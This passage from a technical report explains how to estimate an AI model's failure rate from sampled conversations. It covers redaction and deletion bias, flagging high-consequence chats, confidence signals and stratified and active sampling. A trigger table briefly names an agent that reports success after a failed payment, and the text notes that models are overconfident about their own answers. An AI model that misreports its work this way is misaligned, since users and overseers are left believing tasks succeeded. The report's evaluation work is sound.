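Because $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1, $f$ lies between $(1-u)r$ and $(1-u)r + u$. The width of this range is always $u$, here 40 percentage points. Reading more conversations gives a more precise value of $r$ but doesn't narrow the range. The range would still run from 12% to 52% even if experts read all 600,000.

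Redaction widens the range of possible failure rates. If reviewers can't judge 5% of the readable answers because the filter removed something essential, another 30,000 answers join the unknown group. If 20% of the 570,000 answers they can judge are failures, the overall failure rate lies between 11.4% and 54.4%.

The extremes are unlikely, and a company can narrow the range if it has evidence for tighter limits. If it could show that between 10% and 40% of the unreadable answers fail, the overall rate would lie between 16% and 28%. Assuming that unreadable answers fail as often as readable ones gives 20%, which happens to be correct in this example. In practice, business customers may ask harder questions, or they may write clearer ones and get better answers, and a company can't tell which from consumer chats.

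Business customers could supply some of that evidence without handing over any text. Suppose customers who account for half of the unreadable answers have their own experts judge a random sample by the company's criteria and send back only the totals. If they find 15% of the sample fails, the share still unknown drops to 20% and the range narrows to between 15% and 35%. The company would have to trust that the customers drew the sample properly and applied the criteria the same way.

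Without such evidence, the company can still report that 20% of answers in readable conversations were failures. This figure is useful for fixing the assistant, and it is misleading only if someone leaves out "in readable conversations".

Even this narrower figure can change without any change in the assistant. In an earlier example, 10% of 600,000 writing answers and 35% of 400,000 legal and tax answers were failures. If reviewers can read 60% of each group, the failure rate in the frame is 20%. Suppose a news story about contractors then leads many people with legal and tax questions to opt out, so reviewers can read only 30% of those answers.

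| | Readable before | Failures before | Readable after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 360,000 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 36,000 |
| Legal and tax | 240,000 | 84,000 | 120,000 | 42,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 | 78,000 |
| Failure rate | | 20% | | 16.25% |

The failure rate falls by almost four points, although every answer is as good as before. If the company can count how many of the conversations it can't read are about each topic, as a system like Clio might allow, reweighting by topic brings the rate back to 20%. Reweighting would fail if the people who opted out had more complicated cases than the people who stayed and asked similar questions.

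Some policies let a company read the rated chats of people who have opted out, but using them to fill the gap in the random sample would overstate the failure rate, because users rate failures more often than good answers. Suppose that the 400,000 answers given to these people include 80,000 failures, and that users rate 1% of good answers and 5% of failures, as before. Reviewers may then read 3,200 good answers and 4,000 failures, a failure rate of 56%. If the company applied that rate to all 400,000, it would estimate an overall failure rate of 34% when the truth is 20%. It should keep these conversations separate from the random sample and use them only to find problems to investigate.

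### What remains after deletion

Deletion can bias a record even if every user allowed reviewers to read their conversations. If a company deletes unrated chats after a month but keeps rated ones for years, anyone who later wants to assess last year's answers can look only at the rated ones. With the same rating habits as before, the rated answers from the illustrative month include 8,000 good ones and 10,000 failures. Experts reviewing that archive would find that 56% of the answers had failed, compared with 20% of all answers at the time.

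Comparing one year's archive with the next doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that failures fall from 200,000 to 150,000 a month, but users become more willing to report them and rate 8% of them instead of 5%. The archive then receives 8,500 good answers and 12,000 failures each month. Its failure rate rises from 56% to 59%, although the true rate has fallen from 20% to 15%.

Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in Claude conversations. To look at change over time, they had to use rated conversations, because Anthropic had kept those for longer.

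A company can avoid this without keeping everyone's conversations for years. It can have experts judge a random sample within the retention period, then delete the text and keep the results. Each record would need the expert's verdict, the broad subject, the month, the versions of the assistant and the criteria, and the inclusion probability (the chance that the company would select that conversation), which later analysts need to weight the results correctly. In its safety work, Anthropic already keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven.

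The company should draw the sample soon after the conversations take place. If it waits three weeks, some users will have deleted their conversations, and they may have been more likely to delete an embarrassing medical question than a recipe. If it draws the sample the same day, it knows which conversations it selected and can count any that users delete before review as missing.

Reviewers can't recheck a verdict once the conversation has been deleted. If the company discovers that one reviewer had misunderstood the rule on notice periods, it can't correct that reviewer's verdicts. A later change to the rule isn't a problem, because the old verdicts are still correct for their time. The company also can't apply new criteria to old answers, for example to test whether last year's assistant was as sycophantic as this year's. It could ask a small random group of users for permission to keep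 their conversations longer. Those who agree won't be typical, but the company has expert verdicts for the whole sample, so it can check how much their failure rate differed from the overall rate.

The labels can identify people too. A record that combines a rare disease, a small town and an exact date may point to one person even without the text of the conversation. Labels that give only a broad subject and a month are safer, and they are usually detailed enough to compare versions of the assistant.

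## Finding high-consequence and low-confidence conversations

An expert who spends ten minutes on each conversation can review about fifty in a working day. At that rate, one expert would take about 90 years to review the illustrative assistant's million answers. The company can only review a small sample, but it can include more of the conversations in which an error is likely or would do serious harm. For simplicity, the arithmetic from here on assumes that reviewers are allowed to read any of the million conversations.

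The harm a wrong answer could do has to be judged separately from how likely the answer is to be wrong. A question about a child's dose of medicine is high-consequence even if the answer is almost certainly right. An answer about an obscure football result may well be wrong, but the mistake would not hurt anybody.

### Four questions about consequence

The consequence of a conversation is the harm that a wrong answer in it would do. It depends on four questions:

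1. How bad would an error be?
2. Will the user act on the answer?
3. Can the action be undone?
4. Could the user have noticed the error in time?

A simple rule is to flag a conversation if an error could cause serious harm, someone is likely to act on it, and either the action is hard to undo or the user is unlikely to notice the error in time. The rule requires both serious harm and likely action because a bad answer that nobody acts on usually does little damage. The company should also flag any conversation in which someone's life may be at risk, even if it doesn't meet the other conditions.

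| Conversation | Harm from an error | Will someone act on it? | Can it be undone? | Could the user notice in time? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a child's medicine | Poisoning | Yes, within minutes | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Notice period for the user's flat | Two months' rent | Yes, by sending a letter | Only if the landlord agrees | Not before the landlord replies | Yes |
| Notice period for a character in a novel | A slip in the plot | Yes, in the manuscript | Yes | Perhaps | No |
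| Moving a pension into one fund | Lost savings | Probably | Only at a cost | Not for years | Yes |
| A user describing plans for suicide | Death | Possibly | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Agent deleting old customer files | Lost records | The agent does it itself | Only from a backup | Not until someone needs a file | Yes |
| Agent drafting an email for approval | Embarrassment | Only after the user has read it | Yes, until it is sent | Probably | No |

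The two questions about notice periods show why a list of sensitive subjects isn't enough. A company can instead have a language model answer the four questions for each conversation, then apply the rule to the model's answers. The model should judge the user's situation, not whether the reply was right. It also needs the whole conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* warns that signs of a risk can be subtle and spread over several messages.

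For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, much of the evidence is in the log, which records whether the agent has already called a function that pays, deletes or sends. Agents' work ranges from sorting email to cyber espionage, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so flagging every agent would be too broad, as would flagging every question about law. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, describes checks that include what an agent can do, on whose behalf it acts, and how far the damage could spread. A company could flag payments above a set amount, deletions without a backup and messages to people outside the organisation.

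The fourth question is the hardest to answer from a log. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the model found a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no clear sign that anything had gone wrong in 79% of those failures and did give a sign in 12%. The rest were mixed.

However, a user's silence doesn't prove that they couldn't have noticed a failure. Nearly two thirds of the conversations ended after one exchange, so those users sent no later message in which they could have objected. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. The labels also came from a model using lists of signals, not from experts. When the researchers had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests, failures fell from 42% to under 10% and most were still invisible, but no user was there to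 react. The classifier should therefore consider what the user knows and can check, rather than rely on whether the user objected. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code.

### What the classifier misses

A classifier's recall is the share of true cases it catches. If it catches 80 of 100 high-consequence conversations, its recall is 80%. Reviewers can't find the other 20 by checking only the flagged conversations, so they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

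Suppose the classifier flags 50,000 of the million conversations, and reviewers find that 80% of these, or 40,000, are high-consequence. They then read 5,000 of the 950,000 unflagged conversations and find 50 more. That is 1%, which suggests the classifier missed about 9,500 in total.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught} + \text{missed}} = \frac{40{,}000}{40{,}000 + 9{,}500} \approx 81\%$$

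With only 50 missed cases in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 85%. This check takes less work than a full review, because the reader answers only the four questions and doesn't look up the law on notice periods.

The method works badly for very rare cases. Denver7 reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure counts users, but if the same share applied to the illustrative conversations, there would be 1,500 such conversations a month. If the classifier missed 300 of them, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would contain one or two on average, and about one time in five would contain none. Even if the sample contained none, the classifier could have missed as many as 600. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns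 that small differences in how the company measures such rare events can change its figures considerably.

Reviewers can find more of the missed cases by also looking at conversations that the classifier nearly flagged. This approach has some support in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, which explains that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, a classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable in a crisis, particularly as a flag can also change the reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models.

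### Token probabilities

To find the answers most likely to be wrong, a company needs a measure of confidence for each one. Researchers usually test such measures by AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues used to score people's judgements. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and guessing gives 50%. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be correct. A company that wants the least certain 150,000 conversations needs a good ranking, and needs calibration as well only if it reads the scores as probabilities.

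The cheapest measure comes from the writing process. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

$$C = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The score takes almost no extra computation if the company saves these probabilities as the model generates text.

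But the score can be low because the wording is uncertain even when the facts are not, or the reverse. Suppose the tenant's reply has 200 tokens, and the model gave the word "one" in "one month" a probability of only 40% and every other token 95%. The score would fall from 0.950 to 0.946, a drop too small to notice. *I-CALM* (2026) raises the same concern, that such scores depend on how one combines the token probabilities and that wording and length can distort them.

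When the answer is short, looking only at the token that matters avoids this problem. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), the model's confidence in the first token of its answer had an average AUC of 82% on two sets of factual questions. Agreement in meaning among repeated answers scored 79%, and the model's stated confidence when asked scored 70%. The three models tested were small (seven to eight billion parameters). In a longer reply, the first token might be "You" or "Generally", and the model's confidence in that token doesn't measure its confidence about a notice period.

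### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model answers the tenant's question ten times and gives "one month" four times, "two months" three times and "three months" three times, it is probably guessing. A company can use the share of answers that match the most common one as a confidence score. For longer answers, software first groups those that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a well-known version of this method, then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

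Semantic entropy takes five to ten generations per question (*How Language Models Fail*, 2026), so using it on every conversation in the illustrative month would mean generating five to ten million extra answers. Stopping early when the answers agree reduces that number. In a simulation in Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), stopping early cut the average from 50 answers to about 20 with no increase in errors.

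Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Ding tested this on graduate-level science questions with four options, taking 50 answers per question from GPT models. Ding also ran a smaller check on 48 questions, taking ten answers per question from Claude models.

| Model | Most common answer wrong, all questions | Most common answer wrong, when at least 80% of answers agreed |
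|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

Strong agreement among GPT-4.1's answers to the same question was almost worthless as a sign that they were correct. Agreement was more informative for the mid-sized models, which disagreed with themselves more often. The questions were deliberately hard, and the answer key seems to have been wrong for a few of them, which would make a model that consistently answered those correctly look confidently wrong. Models would make fewer errors on ordinary questions, but the remaining errors could be just as consistent.

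### Asking the model how sure it is

A company can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". This takes one short extra request and works even when the company has no access to token probabilities. But the stated confidence may not match those probabilities, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

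Models usually err towards overconfidence, especially when judging an answer they appear to have written. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The researchers placed the same answer either in the model's earlier message or in the user's. They measured calibration error by sorting the judgements into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

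| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence when the answer appeared as its own | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer was right | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| A percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence. On average, the six models also showed it on maths problems and on questions without listed options. This is surprising because sycophancy should make models more confident in the user's answers.

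Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence. This is easy to do, but its effect on calibration may overstate how much it helps find errors. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers that the models judged were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. If confidence falls equally for right and wrong answers, the same conversations remain at the bottom of the ranking. Before relying on the change, a company should test whether it improves the ranking of answers the company has already reviewed.

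Some of the overconfidence comes from training. In the same study, calibration error measured from token probabilities averaged about 6 points in the original models and 22 points after companies had trained them as assistants and put them in a chat format, while accuracy rose by about 5 points. A more accurate model's confidence scores are therefore not necessarily better for identifying its wrong answers.

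### Disagreement with a second model

A second model might catch an error that the first repeats with confidence. The company can have it answer the question independently and compare the two answers. A cheaper method is to have it read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds the words. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call this cross-model perplexity:

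$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$ of the first model's answer. A high score means that the second model gave the answer's tokens low probability. The second model processes the answer once and generates no text, so the method takes much less compute than having it write its own answer.

The table shows the average AUC of four methods in their tests, all with models of at most eight billion parameters.

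| Method | Work per answer | General knowledge, multiple choice | Trivia | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second model whether the answer is right | One reading | 52% | 53% | 60% |
| Measure the second model's surprise | One reading | 75% | 76% | 62% |
| Compare with the second model's own answer | One new answer | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Compare ten answers from the first model | Ten new answers | 61% | 80% | 73% |

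Measuring surprise worked well on general knowledge and trivia but poorly on maths, where letting the second model solve the problem worked far better. The averages cover only pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate. In one pair where the two models were almost equally accurate on a trivia test with supporting text, the AUC of the surprise score fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A company that already uses its best model to answer users may not have a more accurate model to check it with.

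Both models may also have learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, with more agreement between accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two models were both trained on an outdated web page about tenancy law, the second is unlikely to flag the first's wrong answer to a tenant. Disagreement is still a good reason to review an answer, but reviewers can't safely skip the answers on which models agree.

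### Missing or conflicting sources

If an assistant searches the web or a company's documents, software can record whether it found a source, whether the source exists and supports the claim, and whether two sources contradict each other. A single database lookup can confirm that a law exists, but another model or a person has to read the law to check that it supports the answer.

The closest available evidence comes from law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. Only about half of the laws and other rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Scores for how well an answer addressed the question tended to be higher where correctness was lower (a rank correlation of −0.46), so relevance can't replace checking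 the sources.

If the tenant's assistant cited an invented law, a database lookup would catch it, but the lookup would miss a real law from the wrong country or one that parliament has since replaced. A missing citation doesn't make an answer wrong, because people rarely cite sources for well-known facts such as the capital of Australia. The study shows how often citations are bad, but it didn't test how well a missing or conflicting source predicts a wrong answer.

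It also gives a reason to be cautious about the other signals, which researchers have mostly tested on multiple-choice or short-answer questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. A company can find out which signals work on its own conversations by calculating each signal's AUC on a random sample that experts have reviewed.

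### Three strata

The company can now sort conversations into groups, or strata, before sampling. For the illustrative month, it might calculate the signals that need little computing power for every conversation, and the more demanding ones only where the first signals raise doubts. It would then put the 50,000 conversations flagged as high-consequence in the first stratum, the 150,000 least certain of the others in the second, and the rest in the third. Conversations flagged as high-consequence that are also low-confidence would go only in the first. High-consequence conversations that the classifier missed would be in the other two.

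| Stratum | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 50,000 | 30% | 15,000 | 7.5% |
| Other low-confidence | 150,000 | 50% | 75,000 | 37.5% |
| Remaining | 800,000 | 13.75% | 110,000 | 55% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 100% |

The remaining conversations have the lowest failure rate, but they are so numerous that they contain more than half of the failures. Even if experts reviewed all 200,000 flagged conversations, they would miss 110,000 failures. A better confidence signal would only partly solve this. If 80% of the low-confidence stratum were failures instead of 50%, and the total number of failures stayed the same, the remaining stratum would still contain 65,000 failures, about a third of the total.

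The failure rate among flagged conversations alone is also misleading, at 45%, which is more than twice the true figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on tests the company built from difficult cases don't represent average use. Assuming that all the unflagged answers were good would understate the overall failure rate, at 9%.

### Triggers that combine signals

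Within each stratum, some combinations of signals are worth a closer look because they contradict each other.

| Trigger | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| A thumbs-up on an answer that a model grader fails | A wrong answer that fooled the user, or a mistake by the grader |
| A thumbs-down on an answer that every automatic check passes | A mistaken complaint, or an error that the models share |
| Confident wording, but repeated answers that disagree | A guess that the user had no reason to doubt |
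| Two models that agree, but a cited law that doesn't exist | An invention that both models find plausible |
| An agent that reports success after a failed payment | A task that the user wrongly believes is finished |

The first trigger is especially valuable because complaints can never lead reviewers to these failures. In an earlier version of the example, users gave 8,600 thumbs-up, 1,000 of them to failures, so an expert who read these answers at random would find a failure about 12% of the time. Suppose a model grader, a language model used to judge another model's answers, flags 70% of the failures and 10% of the good answers. The expert would then receive 700 failures and 760 good answers, so 48% of the answers would be failures. The improvement would be smaller if the grader tends to miss the same failures that users miss.

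Combining the signals into one score can also help, though the evidence is limited. When Ding averaged the rankings from three confidence measures on 50 science questions, calibration error fell to 13 points, compared with 30 or more for each measure alone. But agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the combined score did.

Whatever signals a company uses to raise a conversation's chance of review, it should give every conversation that reviewers may read some chance of being drawn at random. If it never sampled a stratum, it would not know the failure rate there, just as it does not know the rate among unreadable conversations. If it skipped the remaining stratum, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 89%, even if it knew the rates in the other two exactly.

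## Setting sample sizes and weighting the results

An expert who reviews fifty conversations a day can check 1,000 in about four weeks. Suppose the company has the budget for 1,000 reviews in the example month. It must choose which of the month's million conversations to review, then use the verdicts to estimate how many answers failed in the whole month.

### A simple random sample

The simplest method gives every conversation the same chance of review. Software assigns each one a random number, sorts the list by that number and takes the first 1,000. The share of failures among them is the estimated failure rate for the month.

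Another sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different share. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth by chance. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ reviews, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true failure rate is 20% and the sample has 1,000 reviews, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way.

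The number of conversations in a month hardly affects this margin. A thousand reviews give about the same precision for ten million conversations as for one million. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes four times as many reviews, and a margin of one point takes about 6,150.

Comparing two versions of the assistant takes even more reviews, since both estimates are uncertain. In an earlier example, the old version failed 20% of the time and the new one 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to review about 6,500 answers from each version. One expert would need 130 working days per version.

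A simple random sample also includes too few of the conversations where errors do the most harm to estimate their failure rate precisely. The high-consequence stratum has 50,000 of the million conversations, so about 50 of the 1,000 reviews would come from it. If 15 of those 50 answers were failures, the estimated failure rate for the stratum would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

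### Stratified sampling

The company can control how many reviews each stratum gets by drawing a separate random sample from each one. It then combines the failure rates in the same way as reweighting by topic, with each stratum counting according to its share of all conversations:

$$\hat{f} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is stratum $h$'s share of the month and $\hat{p}_h$ is the failure rate among its reviewed conversations. In the example, 0.05 × 30% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.80 × 13.75% gives 20%. The standard error is

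$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of reviews in the stratum. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the conversations: 50 high-consequence, 150 low-confidence and 800 remaining. The standard error for the overall rate falls slightly, from 1.26 to 1.20 points. A simple random sample may by chance contain too many low-confidence conversations, which fail more often, and a stratified sample can't.

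The gain can be larger when the strata differ more. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used datasets in which people had already judged every answer. They hid the judgements, revealed only those each sampling method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average. They divided the answers into ten strata, each containing answers with similar scores from a model grader. In eight tests on human preferences, sampling without these strata gave 7% to 62% more squared error than proportional sampling with them.

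More strata aren't always better. One dataset already had four task groups, so using ten strata per group made 40 in all. With a budget of 100 reviews, 30 of those strata got two reviews each. Five strata per group worked better there.

### Weighting by the chance of review

Proportional allocation still leaves only 50 reviews for the high-consequence stratum, so the standard error there is 6.5 points. If the company instead reviews 400 high-consequence conversations, 200 low-confidence ones and 400 of the rest, the standard error in the high-consequence stratum falls to 2.3 points.

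On average, the experts would find 275 failures in this sample, or 27.5%. This overstates the month's failure rate because the company sampled more heavily from the strata with high failure rates. To correct for this, the company has to weight each reviewed conversation by the number of conversations it represents.

| Stratum | Reviews | Chance of review | Weight | Failures found | Failures in the month |
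|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 400 | 1 in 125 | 125 | 120 | 15,000 |
| Other low-confidence | 200 | 1 in 750 | 750 | 100 | 75,000 |
| Remaining | 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 55 | 110,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 275 | 200,000 |

The weighted total is 200,000 failures, which is the true rate of 20%. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule in 1952. It weights each reviewed conversation by one over its inclusion probability:

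$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ is a failure and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the company would select conversation $i$ for review. A failure with a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection appears in one sample in 2,000 on average, and counts as 2,000 failures when it appears. It therefore adds an average of one failure per sample, which is the correct count.

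Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimate from a stratified sample is right on average for any choice of strata and any allocation, as long as every stratum gets at least one review. A bad allocation only makes the estimate less precise.

### How to divide the reviews

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 which allocation gives the most precise overall estimate. His argument starts from the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Each stratum contributes $W_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h$ to the variance, where $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ measures how mixed the verdicts in the stratum are. $S_h$ is zero if the answers are all good or all failures, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them are failures.

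One more review in a stratum reduces its contribution by about $W_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h^2$. If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review there makes the overall estimate more precise. Moving reviews stops helping when the reduction is the same everywhere, which happens when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h S_h$. With $N_h$ for the number of conversations in a stratum and $n$ for the total number of reviews, Neyman allocation is

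$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

Large strata and mixed strata get more reviews. In the example, this gives 61, 201 and 738.

| Reviews (high-consequence, low-confidence, remaining) | Standard error, overall | Standard error, high-consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 150, 800 (proportional) | 1.20 points | 6.5 points |
| 61, 201, 738 (Neyman) | 1.18 points | 5.9 points |
| 400, 200, 400 | 1.48 points | 2.3 points |

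The best possible allocation is barely better than the proportional one, because $S_h$ changes slowly with the failure rate. It is 0.34 in the remaining stratum, where the failure rate is 13.75%, and 0.5 in the low-confidence stratum, where the rate is 50%. Neyman allocation would help more if one large stratum were almost free of failures. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds limited savings. In its example, a model judge predicted human ratings much better in one stratum than in another, and sampling the two at different rates reduced human reviews by up to 12.9%.

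The company also doesn't know $S_h$ until it has reviewed some answers. It could use last month's results or a model grader's predictions, but a bad prediction can make the estimate less accurate than using none. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried allocating reviews by a grader's confidence for 19 question-answering systems. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with proportional allocation, this method reduced squared error for 13 systems, by up to 50%, and increased it for six, by up to 72%.

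In the worst case, the grader gave a probability of almost 1 that the evidence supported the answers in the top stratum, but people agreed for only 77% of them. Those high probabilities had cut the stratum's reviews from 25 to 5, even though people's verdicts were fairly mixed. Overconfidence is a particular danger because making the grader's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

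A pilot can replace the prediction. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, estimates $S_h$ from a few samples in every stratum, then allocates the remaining samples by Neyman's formula. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps updating the allocation as results arrive. But small pilots give unreliable estimates of $S_h$. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used about a fifth of the reviews for a pilot, the resulting allocation was less accurate for all 19 systems than one based on the grader's scores alone. Averaging the two allocations was more accurate than using the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of the eight preference tests. They advise teams with no past reviews to use proportional allocation, which needs neither predictions nor a pilot.

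That advice is sound for a company that only wants the overall failure rate. The 400, 200 and 400 allocation is wasteful for this purpose, because its 1,000 reviews give an estimate only as precise as about 730 drawn completely at random would. But the allocation lets the company learn more about the dangerous cases. A simple random sample would have to include 8,000 conversations to contain 400 high-consequence ones.

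Neyman's rule can justify the unequal split if the company changes what it wants to estimate. For example, if it counts each failure in the high-consequence stratum as ten ordinary failures and wants the most precise estimate of the weighted total, the best allocation is about 395, 129 and 475.

### Rare severe failures

Even 400 reviews may be too few to find the worst failures. Suppose the experts find no answers that could have killed someone among the 400 high-consequence conversations they review. If the true rate of such answers in the stratum were $r$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-r)^{400}$. That chance drops to 5% when $r$ is about 0.75%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. But the stratum's 50,000 conversations could still contain nearly 375 such answers.

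Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after $n$ reviews without a case is about $3/n$. The proportional sample includes 50 high-consequence reviews, so if none found a case, the limit would be 6%, or 3,000 conversations. To lower it to 0.1%, or 50 conversations, the experts would have to review 3,000 conversations without finding a case.

The limits are much wider in the remaining stratum. If the experts found no severe failures in their 400 reviews there, the rate could also be as high as 0.75%, but that would mean 6,000 conversations. If they found one, the estimate would rise to 2,000 conversations, and the true number could be from about 50 to 11,000.

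Narrowing this range with more expert reviews is expensive. A severe failure in the remaining stratum is a high-consequence conversation that the classifier missed, so the company would do better to improve the classifier's recall first. Reviewers may also find severe failures faster by following up on complaints, and one confirmed case can be enough to justify a fix.

### Active sampling

Within a stratum, every conversation has the same chance of review, even if some answers are far more doubtful than others. Active sampling gives each conversation its own chance of review, which rises with a model's uncertainty about it. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes a six-step method, which the company could apply as follows.

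1. A model grader gives every answer a probability of failure, $p$, and predicts the likelier verdict.
2. Software calculates an uncertainty score, which is twice the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The score is 1 when the grader is undecided and 0 when it is certain.
3. The software makes each conversation's chance of review proportional to its score, and scales the chances so that they add up to the budget.
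4. It mixes these chances with an equal chance for every conversation.
5. It makes a separate random draw for each conversation, and experts review the ones it selects.
6. The estimate starts from the average of the grader's predictions. It then adds the errors that the experts found, each divided by that conversation's chance of review. This kind of correction is called prediction-powered inference.

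Ideally, an item's chance of review would be proportional to the expected size of the grader's error. Nobody knows that size in advance, so the uncertainty score takes its place. Because each item is drawn independently, the number of reviews varies, typically falling within about 30 of a target of 1,000.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census records and protein data. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, it needed over 85% fewer survey responses than ordinary random sampling without a model. Most of that reduction came from the model's predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask, since random sampling with the same predictions needed only about a third more responses than active sampling. The choice of records mattered more in the census test, where active sampling needed over 60% fewer records than random sampling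 with the same model.

#### Why the chances need a floor

The equal chance in the fourth step keeps every conversation's chance of review from getting close to zero. The table shows its effect for a budget of 1,000 reviews, a million conversations and an average uncertainty score of 0.2. In the last two columns, the grader's scores and the equal chance each have half the weight.

| Grader's probability of failure | Chance of review, no floor | Weight | Chance of review, with floor | Weight |
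|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 0.3% | 333 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.055% | 1,818 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.0505% | 1,980 |

Suppose the grader is undecided about the 200,000 flagged conversations, but gives each of the remaining 800,000 a failure probability of 0.1% when 13.75% of them actually fail. Without the floor, the experts would read only about eight of the 800,000 and would typically find one failure. Each failure they found would count as 100,000. The estimated overall failure rate would therefore be around 9%, 19% or 29% if they found none, one or two, respectively.

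With the floor, they would read about 400 of the remaining conversations, and no verdict would count for more than 2,000.

This problem also occurs with real data. When Zrnic and Candès trained a model on only ten survey responses, active sampling with that model did worse than uniform sampling, which gives everyone the same chance of selection. Retraining the model as responses came in solved the problem. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) traced a similar failure with a poorly trained model to extreme chances of selection.

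To fix this, they combine active and uniform sampling, setting the mix from an estimate of the model's errors and allowing for mistakes in that estimate. In their election test, this did better than either method alone. It is guaranteed to do no worse than uniform sampling only when the sample is large and the error estimate is good enough.

#### Results on language models

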